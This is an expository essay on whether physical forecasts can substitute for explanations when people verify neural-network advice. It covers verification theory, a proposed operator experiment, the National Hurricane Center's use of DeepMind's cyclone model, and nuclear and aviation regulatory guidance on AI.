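Their main example is a maze. An AI answers that there is a way through and highlights the path. Finding a path may take a long search, but a person can check the highlighted one by following it from start to finish, without knowing how the AI found it. If the path is open, they can accept the answer, and if it runs into a wall, they can solve the maze unaided. Even here, the check can confirm that there is a way through but can't rule one out, since another path may be open when the highlighted one is blocked.

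Most explanations do not offer such a check. Suppose an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights the words "the special effects wowed me". Those words may have determined the label, but the reviewer may go on to say that the film was terrible. A bad explanation can also make a correct answer look wrong, because an answer can be right for the wrong reason.

Fok and Weld applied their theory to 29 earlier tests, checking whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 24 of the tests, they judged that the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer. The pair did not outperform both the person and the AI in 21 of these. In the other three it did, but it performed equally well when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five tests, the explanation did let people verify the answer, and the pair did better than either alone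 every time.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the tests themselves, after the results were known. The theory is useful to a display designer only if people can tell in advance which explanations allow verification. Cohen and colleagues' experiments are a helpful test of the theory because they came later.

The theory fits the logic questions quite well. Fok and Weld predicted that, if an AI has to name the nearest of three exits from a maze, showing the path to one exit will not help much, because the person cannot tell whether another is nearer. Showing the shortest path to all three should help. Cohen and colleagues asked GPT-5 for a short explanation of every answer option, which let students compare the options in the same way. They also tested expert-written explanations from an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which Fok and Weld had classed as not allowing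 verification, and these helped much less. But nobody compared explanations of one option with explanations of all of them, so the AI text's better wording or greater detail might account for its larger benefit.

A probability of 40 percent gives a student nothing to check, yet students who saw probabilities caught the most errors on the visual puzzles. If that difference is real, people can also catch mistakes by learning when to be suspicious. Fok and Weld accept that people can use what they know of an AI's past performance to decide which answers to examine. Air traffic controllers use their knowledge of a conflict tool's weaknesses in the same way. But probabilities help only if they are informative, and on the logic questions GPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

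Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest that a checkable explanation helps only if people also make the effort to check it. Fok and Weld consider how much effort verification takes, and a busy operator may find even an easy check too much work.

People also have to correct the errors they catch. Fok and Weld imagine two people who can always tell when an AI is wrong, and an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time. Alone, one person can solve 80 percent of the problems and the other 50 percent. With the AI's help, they reach 82 and 55 percent. Perfect detection adds little if the person cannot find a better answer. Bainbridge had earlier raised this worry about operators who have lost the skill to run the plant.

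By this theory, physical outputs should work well when the operator can check them quickly, as with the cooling loop's outlet temperature, and poorly when nobody can confirm them in time, as with a prediction that a pump will fail tomorrow. A single forecast, like the path to a single exit, also does not show whether another action would be better. Showing forecasts for 50, 45 and 40 MW side by side would let the operator compare all three.

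### The experiment that would compare them

The studies above do not settle whether physical outputs can replace explanations. Dix and colleagues came closest. They showed a ranking of sensors and a chart of expected readings on one screen, but they collected ratings and did not test either display alone. Lau and colleagues' reactor experiment tested physical relations with licensed crews, but gave them no advice from a network. Haag's meta-analysis compared explained advice with unexplained advice, which sometimes came with a confidence score.

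A direct comparison would need four displays: the network's advice alone, the advice with an explanation, the advice with physical forecasts, and the advice with both. Four groups of licensed operators would each use one display in a plant simulator. All groups should receive the same advice from the same network in the same situations, which would avoid the main weakness of Cohen and colleagues' second experiment. The displays should also contain similar amounts of information, since a fuller screen may persuade people just by looking thorough.

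The choice of mistakes would largely determine the result, so the experiment should include several kinds. The examples below use the cooling loop.

| Mistake in the advice | What an explanation could reveal | What a forecast could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Raise power to 65 MW | Little, if the network cites the usual readings | An outlet at 332 °C, above the limit |
| Cut power because of vibration in an unconnected pump | The irrelevant reading | An outlet at 320 °C without the cut, so no obvious need for it |
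| Take no action while the coolant pump is failing | That the network ignored the pump's vibration | Nothing at first, then a growing gap between the forecast flow and the flow meter |

The main measure should be how well operators tell right advice from wrong. Counting rejections is not enough, because a display could make operators suspicious of everything. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d′ (d-prime):

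d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. If operators accept 90 percent of right advice and 50 percent of wrong advice, d′ is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. If another display lowers these figures to 80 and 33 percent, d′ is 0.84 + 0.44, which is again 1.28. The operators catch more mistakes with the second display, but only because they reject more advice, both right and wrong. Researchers should also record what operators do after rejecting the advice and how long they take. They could ask about trust at the end.

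Such an experiment would have to be larger than most of those above. Suppose explanations let operators catch 40 percent of mistakes and forecasts let them catch 60 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 97 independent responses to wrong advice for each display. But responses from the same person are not independent. If each operator meets m mistakes and the correlation between that person's responses is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

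1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With eight mistakes per operator and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.4. The experiment would then need about 233 responses per display, which would take 30 operators, or 120 for all four displays. Few plants employ that many, so several utilities would have to take part. Letting each operator use every display would reduce the number, but practice with one display could affect performance with the next.

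The network's mistakes in the simulator should also be rare, because people watch a reliable system less closely when they have other work to do. In Cohen and colleagues' second and third experiments, four in every ten answers shown to students were wrong, which is unlike routine control-room work. But if the network were wrong 2 percent of the time, each operator would have to work through about 400 recommendations to see eight mistakes. A practical experiment might use a higher error rate for most operators and a realistic one for a smaller group, to check whether the displays rank in the same order at both rates.

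If operators with forecasts alone caught every kind of mistake as well as operators who also had explanations, the explanations would add nothing at the moment of decision. More likely, explanations would help with mistakes like the power cut prompted by an unconnected pump. Even then, operators might not be the best people to read them. Fok and Weld suggest that explanations may be more useful for finding faults in a model during development. An engineer who saw the network respond to the wrong pump could correct it before it reached the control room.

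## What hurricane forecasting shows about trust without explanations

Hurricane forecasters have already had to decide how far to trust a neural network whose forecasts come without explanations. The US National Hurricane Center issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Its operations chief, Dan Brown, explains in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that it began using AI models in live forecasting in late June 2025. The most accurate of these models, from Google DeepMind, predicts a storm's track and its intensity, meaning the strength of its winds. By the model's second season, its track forecasts were clearly better than the official ones, though nobody could fully explain why.

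### Solving equations and learning patterns

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates the forces on the air in each one. For the eastward wind u, the calculation is roughly

rate of change of u = −(1/ρ) × ∂p/∂x + f × v + friction

Here ρ is air density, ∂p/∂x is how steeply pressure rises towards the east, v is the northward wind, and f represents the Earth's rotation. Each term stands for a physical process, so a meteorologist can look for the process behind a surprising forecast.

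DeepMind's model has no such terms. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, describe a network that takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and produces the state six hours ahead:

X(t + 6 h) = F[X(t), X(t − 6 h), z]

X contains temperature, humidity, wind and other quantities across the globe, F is the trained network, and z is a list of 32 random numbers. Feeding the result back in 60 times gives a 15-day forecast. Each new z gives a slightly different forecast, and together these form an ensemble. The network also outputs each storm's position, peak wind, central pressure and the extent of its strong winds.

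The developers trained the network on a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1979 and on records of nearly 5,000 storms. Training minimises a score that, for a quantity such as wind speed, is

score = average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |x − x′|

where x and x′ are random draws from the ensemble and y is what happened. Suppose the wind reaches 110 knots. If half the ensemble predicts 100 knots and half 120, the score is 10 − 5 = 5. If every member predicts 100, it is 10, which is worse. The score therefore rewards an ensemble that admits its uncertainty, but it does not depend on how the network reaches its forecasts.

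Even the developers cannot fully explain the model's results. It forecasts intensity accurately using data points 28 km apart, although forecasters had thought this required very fine detail around the storm's core. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) calls the reason for this accuracy an open research question.

### The record

The Center issues a forecast every six hours during a storm, with positions and wind speeds for 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season, staff compare each forecast with the storm's final reconstructed path. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, define skill as the percentage improvement over a baseline:

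skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

For tracks, the baseline is a simple model that uses past storms and the current storm's motion but not the surrounding weather. If the baseline misses by 200 nautical miles and the official forecast misses by 56, the skill is 72 percent. The Center's Atlantic forecasts reached that level 48 and 60 hours ahead in 2025.

The comparison is fair because it includes only guidance available to forecasters before their deadline and scores every model on the same set of forecasts. The table also includes 2026 season-to-date figures from WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

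| Season | DeepMind's track forecasts | DeepMind's intensity forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2025 | Slightly better than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours | Worse than the official forecast at 12 and 96 hours, about equal otherwise |
| Eastern Pacific, 2025 | Better than the official forecast from 48 to 120 hours | Best single model to 48 hours, then behind regional physics models |
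| Atlantic and Pacific, 2026, to 6 September | Better than the official forecast, by up to 30 percent at five days | About equal to the official forecast, behind the best blend of models |

The 2025 figures exclude the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific because the model was not yet available. They also contain fewer independent tests than the number of forecasts suggests, because the Center's 240 Atlantic forecasts that year came from only 13 named storms, and successive forecasts of one storm tend to share the same error.

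In mid-October 2026, the model was still ahead of the official track forecast in both oceans, according to preliminary figures in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026). The Center published its 2025 verification at the end of March 2026, so final figures for 2026 are probably some months away. They will be more informative about the Pacific than the Atlantic, where only one of ten named storms became a hurricane (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026).

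In 2025, forecasters who had the model's output issued slightly worse track forecasts at many lead times than the model did alone. On average, they relied on it too little. But they had good reason to be cautious with a new model, and they also want their forecasts to stay consistent from one update to the next. Brown told AFP that a single model's forecast can swing wildly between runs, and it is hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that keeps changing. When Hurricane Lowell passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors, but its forecasts shifted far more than the official ones. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

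Forecasters also did better than the models at predicting rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in a day. But that comparison covers 2023 to 2025, so most of it predates the AI models.

### How the Center came to trust the model

The Center began with testing rather than an explanation. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* describes testing the new tools before anyone used them for operational decisions. During the 2025 season, forecasters consulted them alongside older guidance and learned where they did well. In 2026 the Center added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which blend the forecasts of several models.

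Blending works best when models make different mistakes. If two models each have a typical error of 60 nautical miles and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of the two has a typical error of

60 × √[(1 + ρ) ÷ 2]

This is 42 nautical miles if the errors are unrelated, but 57 if their correlation is 0.8. Hogsett values the AI models partly because their errors differ from those of physics-based models. Some consensus aids also weight each model by its past performance, which is a numerical way of calibrating trust, at least on average.

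The two kinds of model are not fully independent. A physics-based model helped produce the historical weather data used to train DeepMind's network, and another helps produce the starting conditions for each forecast. A mistake in those conditions could cause errors in both kinds of forecast.

Disagreement between models also doesn't show which one is right. Before Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October 2026, physics-based models predicted a slower storm farther west, while AI models predicted a track farther east. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) reports that on 7 October the Center moved its track east but kept it west of DeepMind's. Isaias came ashore two days later at Destin, in the Florida Panhandle. According to Lowry, DeepMind's model had the closest location and, three days ahead, had predicted the time of landfall to within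 a few hours. The main physics-based ensembles were too far west and at least a day late. They gave forecasters a real alternative to consider, but following it would have made this forecast worse.

The people who scored the model also helped develop it. Cangialosi and Martinez are co-authors of Alet and colleagues' paper, as are Hogsett and Franklin, who compiled the 2026 figures. A nuclear regulator would probably not accept such a close relationship. But the forecasts were on file before the storms arrived, and the scoring method is much older than the model, so there was little room for favouritism.

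The Center still wants explanations. Hogsett says one disadvantage of AI systems is that people must keep working out "why the model generated the result that it produced", and expects research to give a fuller answer in a few years. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, says in Meszaros (2026), *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that not knowing why the model is right makes forecasters "a little uncomfortable". These experts would like an explanation, but they rely on the model without one.

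### What forecasters say affects their trust

Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, interviewed 16 US National Weather Service forecasters, mostly for about 90 minutes each. Nine examined an experimental network that predicts thunderstorm type, and seven examined a different kind of AI model that predicts large hail. The forecasters read a short introduction, rated the tool's trustworthiness from 0 to 10, and then sorted six further facts by whether each raised, lowered or didn't affect their trust.

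The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three forecasters declined to give one because they knew too little. The tool's verification results raised trust for 14 of the 16 forecasters, more than any other information that both groups saw. A description of the AI technique raised it for 13, and details of the training data and of the developers each raised it for 11. All nine who could explore the storm-type predictions on an interactive map trusted them more afterwards, partly because the storms appeared where and when their own understanding of the weather led them to expect.

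Before the interviews, the forecasters had also rated 20 kinds of information. All 16 said that knowing why a tool works or fails was essential or useful while learning to use it. But at least half rated seven other kinds as essential in both training and live forecasting, including the tool's verification record, its known ways of failing and a comparison with observations. One forecaster wanted training before the season to explain how the probabilities were calculated, but did not necessarily want that explanation on the day of a storm. Another said, "I don't trust black boxes," while a third said that a tool's workings would not matter if it performed well.

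Nearly every fact raised the forecasters' trust, which makes the study weaker evidence on calibration. They never had to tell a good forecast from a bad one, so their answers don't show whether the facts made their trust more accurate or only increased it.

Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML*, combined these interviews with 13 later ones about a tool for predicting coastal fog. They did not tell 12 of the 29 forecasters that the tool was AI until the end. None of the 12 thought less of it afterwards, and several cared mainly about how well it performed. One said the label would probably make a tool seem better, which is a poor reason to trust it. Some forecasters in the later interviews named global AI weather models, but the interviewers had not designed their questions around these models. Most of the evidence on trust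 in global models therefore comes from forecasters' public statements and the Center's use of the models.

### Storms stronger than the training data

A network's good record on past storms may not extend to a storm stronger than any it has learned from. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained several versions of FourCastNet, an earlier AI weather model, on the same historical data, but removed all storms of Categories 3 to 5, the three strongest classes, from one version's data. They then tested the versions on Category 5 storms.

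All versions forecast global weather about equally well, but the one trained without strong storms could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately. It had not learned to extrapolate from weaker ones. The ordinary scores did not reveal this failure, which appeared only when someone tested for it. When the researchers removed strong storms in only one ocean region from the training data, the network kept some skill there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

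Later studies found similar weaknesses without removing any data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) state their finding in their title, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, another early AI model, predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall but worse for the rare typhoons that turned abruptly.

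Newer models predict storm tracks much better. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three of them on a total of 178 tropical cyclones. In 2025 DeepMind's model forecast location better than the leading European physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of the 41 storms they could compare. Its advantage was larger near cyclones than over the globe as a whole, so skill at everyday weather had carried over to rare events.

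The same model's weather maps still underestimated peak winds, as do its training data. Its wind speeds and air pressures nevertheless varied together realistically, so a storm that was too weak could easily pass a check for physical consistency. Someone who understands a forecast of 100 knots still can't tell from it that the true figure will be 130.

Developers can correct a weakness like this once they have measured it. Alet and colleagues trained their network directly on recorded peak winds as well as on weather maps, which may partly explain its competitive intensity scores. In 2025, the AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted intensity less accurately than a simple estimate from past storms would have. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, August 2026) presented a remedy.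 WPLG Local 10 reports that the correction cut the error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms, though so far it works only for single forecasts, not for the ensembles that forecasters prefer.

Hurricane Melissa was one of three Category 5 storms in the Atlantic in 2025. Hogsett says AI models identified its likely track and intensity very early, which is encouraging. But the models' training data included earlier Category 5 storms, so Melissa did not repeat the test that Sun and colleagues ran.

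### What made trust possible

The Center's experience shows that experts will rely on a neural network that does not explain its reasoning, and that its forecasts can deserve that trust. This is good evidence that tested reliability can be enough. It is weaker evidence that physical outputs can replace explanations, because the forecasters also had frequent feedback, competing models and a network with a strong record. There was no comparison group that received the same forecasts without physical units or with explanations added.

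Comparing models shows that neither physical units nor known equations were sufficient for trust. The European AI model also gives wind speeds in knots, yet Lowry warned readers to be wary of its ensembles' intensity forecasts because they had been too low. Meteorologists understand the physics behind the main American physics-based model, but it was among the least accurate for Atlantic tracks in 2025. A model's record seems to have mattered most, though physical units made that record easy to build. Anyone can measure how many nautical miles a predicted position was from the storm, but an instruction to evacuate a county has no such error to measure.

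Forecasters also had partial explanations, because DeepMind's model predicts winds and pressures around the globe as well as the storm's track. A forecaster can see, for example, that a predicted turn coincides with a weakening area of high pressure, even if nobody knows why the network predicts that weakening. This information resembles the physical grounds that an ecological display gives a plant operator.

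An emergency at a power plant differs from this setting in several ways.

| Condition | Hurricane forecast | Advice in a plant emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Begins within 12 hours, for a forecast issued every six hours | Rare, because emergencies are rare |
| Effect of acting on it | The storm's path stays the same | The plant's behaviour changes |
| Independent comparison | Several physics-based models | A plant simulator, if it is fast enough |
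| Time to decide | About three hours | Sometimes only minutes |

The second difference, which matters as much as the first, is that the Center can check its forecast whatever people do, because evacuating a city does not change the hurricane's path. An unnecessary power cut is hard to recognise afterwards, so even a long series of emergencies would give a less certain record than the same number of storms.

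The Center issued 538 forecasts across its two oceans in 2025, far more than the nine or so emergencies a year in the earlier example of the US reactor fleet. Those emergencies would also be spread over plants of different designs.

A utility could still copy much of what the Center did. It could run a network alongside its existing tools for a year before anyone acted on the output, score every temperature forecast against the instruments, and keep a separate physics-based simulator for comparison. Operators would then have good reason to rely on the network in the conditions it had been tested in, but the scores would not justify relying on it in an accident unlike any in its training data. When trained without strong storms, FourCastNet predicted ordinary weather just as well but failed on Category 5 hurricanes. Engineers who looked only at its score on ordinary weather would have had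 no reason to expect that failure.

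## What regulators ask for when the stakes are high

The National Hurricane Center could decide for itself when to start relying on DeepMind's model, but a reactor owner or aircraft maker has to convince a regulator first, often before the system has any service record. Nuclear and aviation regulators have begun to publish material, most of it advisory, on what might convince them. They generally want both explanations and independent checks.

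### A mock case for a nuclear plant

In 2025 the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency started the RegLab project, in which regulators, plant owners and technology developers work through a hypothetical use of a new technology. The first exercise ran from August to October 2025. Sefta and Smeatham (2025), in *International Regulatory Sandbox*, explain that these exercises do not endorse a technology or permanently change any rules. The agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* lists regulators and technical bodies from Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States as supporters.

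Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes the procedure. Participants worked from a problem to an AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data, then wrote a mock version of the case a plant owner would submit for approval. The case covered safety, security, environmental protection and safeguards against the misuse of nuclear material. Participants then examined it in two workshops.

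The report on the exercise, published in April 2026, concludes that explainability is essential for justifying such a system but is not enough on its own when safety depends heavily on the system. The participants also wanted AI systems to "show their working" in a form that is quantifiable and auditable. Many explanations would not meet both requirements. For example, a Shapley credit of 0.40 for coolant flow is quantified, but an auditor cannot use it to decide whether an alarm was right. If the system instead reports that the cooling loop's heat balance is out by 12.5 MW, the auditor can recalculate that figure from the logged readings.

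The participants were most cautious about using AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits. Suppose a cooling loop normally runs at 320 °C, and its owner raises this to 326 °C because the forecasts are good. A previously harmless forecasting error of five degrees could now take the outlet past the 330 °C limit. The network would therefore need much stronger supporting evidence, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

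These conclusions are the judgement of experts who discussed a hypothetical system. Nobody tested whether explanations or physical checks caught more faults.

### Defence in depth

For high-stakes uses, the participants relied on defence in depth, the principle that a plant should have several independent layers of protection so that one failure cannot cause an accident. In the cooling loop, the control system holds the temperature steady, the operator can cut power if the temperature still rises, and an automatic shutdown triggers if the operator doesn't act.

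They suggested two ways to fit a neural network into this scheme, neither of which requires anyone to follow the network's reasoning. In a hybrid model, fixed rules or a physics model would corroborate the network's output. Alternatively, the plant could keep its conventional methods and use the network as a second analysis.

The benefit depends on whether the layers fail separately. With invented numbers, suppose a network misses one developing fault in 50 and a physics check misses one in 20. If the misses are independent, both layers miss

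1/50 × 1/20 = 1/1,000

of the faults. Now suppose that in one case in 200 a bad flow meter misleads both. The share that both miss becomes

1/200 + (199/200 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/167

which is six times as high. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared meter, so improving the network would barely reduce it. A regulator therefore needs to know where the physics model gets its readings as well as how accurate it is.

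### Whether anyone can check the output in time

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC) had already set out a similar approach in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which sorts AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how independently the system acts. Where failure would be serious, the division depends largely on whether people have time to verify the output before it is used. They have time when a tool helps to design or maintain safety equipment, but may not when an AI system controls or protects the plant. In that case, either the AI has to work or a more robust system has to contain its failure.

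The three regulators wrote that it was not yet feasible to interpret how an AI system's output relates to its inputs, that no method existed to quantify an AI component's failure probability, and that testing alone could not provide significant assurance for most AI systems. The claim about failure probability is too strong for conditions that engineers can test often enough, but regulators also have to consider conditions that nobody thought to test.

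They suggested getting assurance from the design around the network, for example by having conventional equipment limit its inputs and outputs. If the cooling loop's controller blocks any power change above 10 percent, a faulty network cannot cause a larger one. This protects against wrong actions better than against missing ones, because a network that recommends nothing while a pump fails stays within its output limits.

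The regulators still expected people to understand something about the network. If a plant relies on other equipment to contain the network's failures, its owner has to know how the network could fail.

Operators trust control-room gauges because the gauges are reliable and predictable, and because comparing one with another usually exposes a fault. Operators can also memorise the logic circuits behind the controls. When a neural network forecasts a physical quantity, they can check the forecast against a gauge, but they have no memorised circuit to help them predict what the network will do in an unfamiliar situation.

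The British regulator later commissioned Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which recommends analysing the whole system, including its operators, before the AI component. Adelard also points out that developers often cannot specify what an AI system should do, a problem that comes before explaining its decisions. Physical outputs make it easier to write requirements that can be tested. "Detect abnormal behaviour" is hard to test, but engineers can test whether forecasts of the outlet temperature ten minutes ahead stay within two degrees.

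Adelard also expects that operators may have to diagnose an AI system's faults as they emerge, which is harder than rejecting a bad recommendation. When a forecast disagrees with the thermometer, the operator knows that something is wrong. But the operator needs training on how the network fails, or some explanation of how it works, to tell whether the cause is a bad sensor or a situation unlike any the network was trained on.

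### Two kinds of explanation in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes two kinds of explainability in its March 2024 concept paper. Operational explainability is for pilots, air traffic controllers, their supervisors and maintenance engineers while they use a system. Development and post-operations explainability is for the engineers who build the system, the authorities who certify it and the investigators who examine accidents.

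An operational explanation counts as relevant if the person can use it to judge whether the decision is appropriate. This is close to Fok and Weld's idea that an explanation helps when it lets someone verify the answer. EASA suggests that an explanation might cover the goal of the decision, the circumstances the system considered, the assumptions behind its training, and its steps or the weight it gave each factor. Physical quantities can express the goal and the circumstances, such as keeping two aircraft five nautical miles apart when one is gaining on the other, but not the training assumptions or the weight given to each factor.

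How much explanation the user needs depends on how much authority the system has. EASA asks for nothing beyond existing display rules when AI only improves the information on the screen, but it asks for explanations once AI recommends a decision. A fully autonomous system has no user to receive explanations, but engineers and investigators need them at every level of autonomy.

EASA does not accept either kind of explanation in place of evidence that the system works. It considers explainability impractical without prior confidence in the system's performance. It also wants the system to indicate its confidence and monitor whether its inputs and outputs stay within the approved range.

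EASA (2026) released a proposed new version of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to more advanced automation and more types of AI. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, the draft keeps the distinction between the two kinds of explainability.

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers watch two computer agents direct simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules, and Falcon searches for the best plans for several aircraft together. Neither was described as a neural network. The display gave operational explanations by marking which other aircraft constrained the agent's decision, and for Falcon it also drew the planned routes.

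The controllers used these displays to find mistakes. They judged that Hawk was treating an aircraft as a risk when it posed no real danger, because the aircraft behind was catching up at only 12 knots and would take 25 minutes to gain five nautical miles. Falcon's fuller display was harder to interpret. Seeing either agent's reasons did not guarantee trust, and controllers lost confidence when an agent repeatedly failed to plan early enough. The findings are preliminary, but they suggest that the most useful explanation for a controller may be a short one about the traffic.

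Regulators and operators do not fully agree on how far checking outputs can replace scrutiny of the tool itself. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that AI tools used by approved organisations may need no qualification of their own if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. This is the clearest case of a regulator accepting such checks, but "fully" is a strict condition, and a heat balance that leaves the split between two pipes undetermined would not meet it. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers black boxes unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions.

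### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk across many industries. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks, and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

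Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Where appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its capabilities and limitations, notice malfunctions, stay aware of the risk of over-reliance, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system safely.

Neither article requires an operator to follow the network's internal calculations. A predicted temperature shown beside its limit is easy to interpret, so it could do much to meet that part of the law. It would not show the network's limitations, such as poor forecasts during start-up, so operators would have to learn about those through testing, instructions and training.

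These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that this was partly so that companies would have the necessary standards and guidelines first. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* places critical infrastructure in the first group. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirmed in July that the amendments were in force.

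The Act treats aviation separately, because Article 108 has EASA build the requirements into aviation rules. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for this and told Halldale that a second proposal would connect them to existing aviation regulations.

| Text | Status |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Binding law, with obligations that start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EASA's detailed specifications, November 2025 | Proposal |
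| EASA's concept paper | Advice, with a new version proposed in June 2026 |
| CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's paper | Neither requirements nor guidance, according to its disclaimer |
| RegLab report | Findings of a discussion exercise |
| Adelard's report | Research for a regulator |

There are few binding rules about AI, but nuclear plant owners must already demonstrate that they control the risks of everything they do, and existing standards for control rooms and safety software still apply. Owners have to work out which parts of those standards fit a neural network and how to cover the gaps.

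### Operators, engineers and investigators

Suppose the cooling loop's pump is slowly failing. The network keeps forecasting 320 °C and recommending no action until the outlet reaches 330 °C and the plant shuts down automatically. Three people will want to know what went wrong with the forecast, at different times and for different reasons.

| Person | Purpose | What the physical output provides | What is still missing |
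|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | To act within minutes | A forecast to compare with instruments and limits | Whether the network tends to fail in these conditions |
| Engineer | To find and correct the fault | Errors to measure over many cases | Which inputs or training examples caused them |
| Investigator | To reconstruct events | A record of what the network predicted and when | Why it made that prediction |

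The physical output helps the operator most. If the screen also shows a flow forecast, a mismatch with the flow meter is reason enough to distrust the advice. A list of the inputs behind the forecast might help too, but the operator would have to read it while the outlet is warming.

Engineers have more time than operators, but they have the harder task of finding out why the network fails. Forecast errors may show that it does badly whenever a pump fails slowly, but not whether it ignores vibration or has learned to treat vibration as safe, and those faults need different repairs. To find out, an engineer can change the vibration reading and see how the forecast responds, or examine the network's internal values. EASA wants the explanations given to engineers to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, reveal bias left over from training and help rule out unintended behaviour. *Explainable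 AI* (2026) similarly argues that certifying a network on performance alone leaves its failure modes poorly understood, while explanations can help engineers correct them before they cause harm.

Engineers also have to know where the physical numbers came from. Some networks imitate a slower physics model, and EASA asks applicants to document both the accuracy of that model and the extra uncertainty the network adds. If a network stays within 0.4 degrees of a simulator that is itself up to 2 degrees wrong, its forecast could be off by 2.4 degrees. Comparing the network only with the simulator would miss most of that error.

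The investigator needs reliable records above all. EASA asks for enough data to reconstruct the order of the system's inputs and outputs, identify any breakdown in communication with the user, and find unexpected behaviour that helps explain the accident. An airborne system needs a crashworthy memory. A plant needs only modest storage, since 391 readings a second at four bytes each come to about 135 megabytes a day. The record should include what was on the operator's screen, because failing to display a correct forecast is a different failure from making a wrong one.

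Such a record would show that the network forecast 320 °C while the flow was falling. To find out why, investigators would have to run the recorded readings through the exact version of the network that was running that day, changing one reading at a time. They would not need a recording of its internal values, since the same inputs reproduce them, provided the plant also saved any random numbers the network used. If the utility has since retrained the network and kept no copy of the old version, investigators may never learn why it made that forecast.
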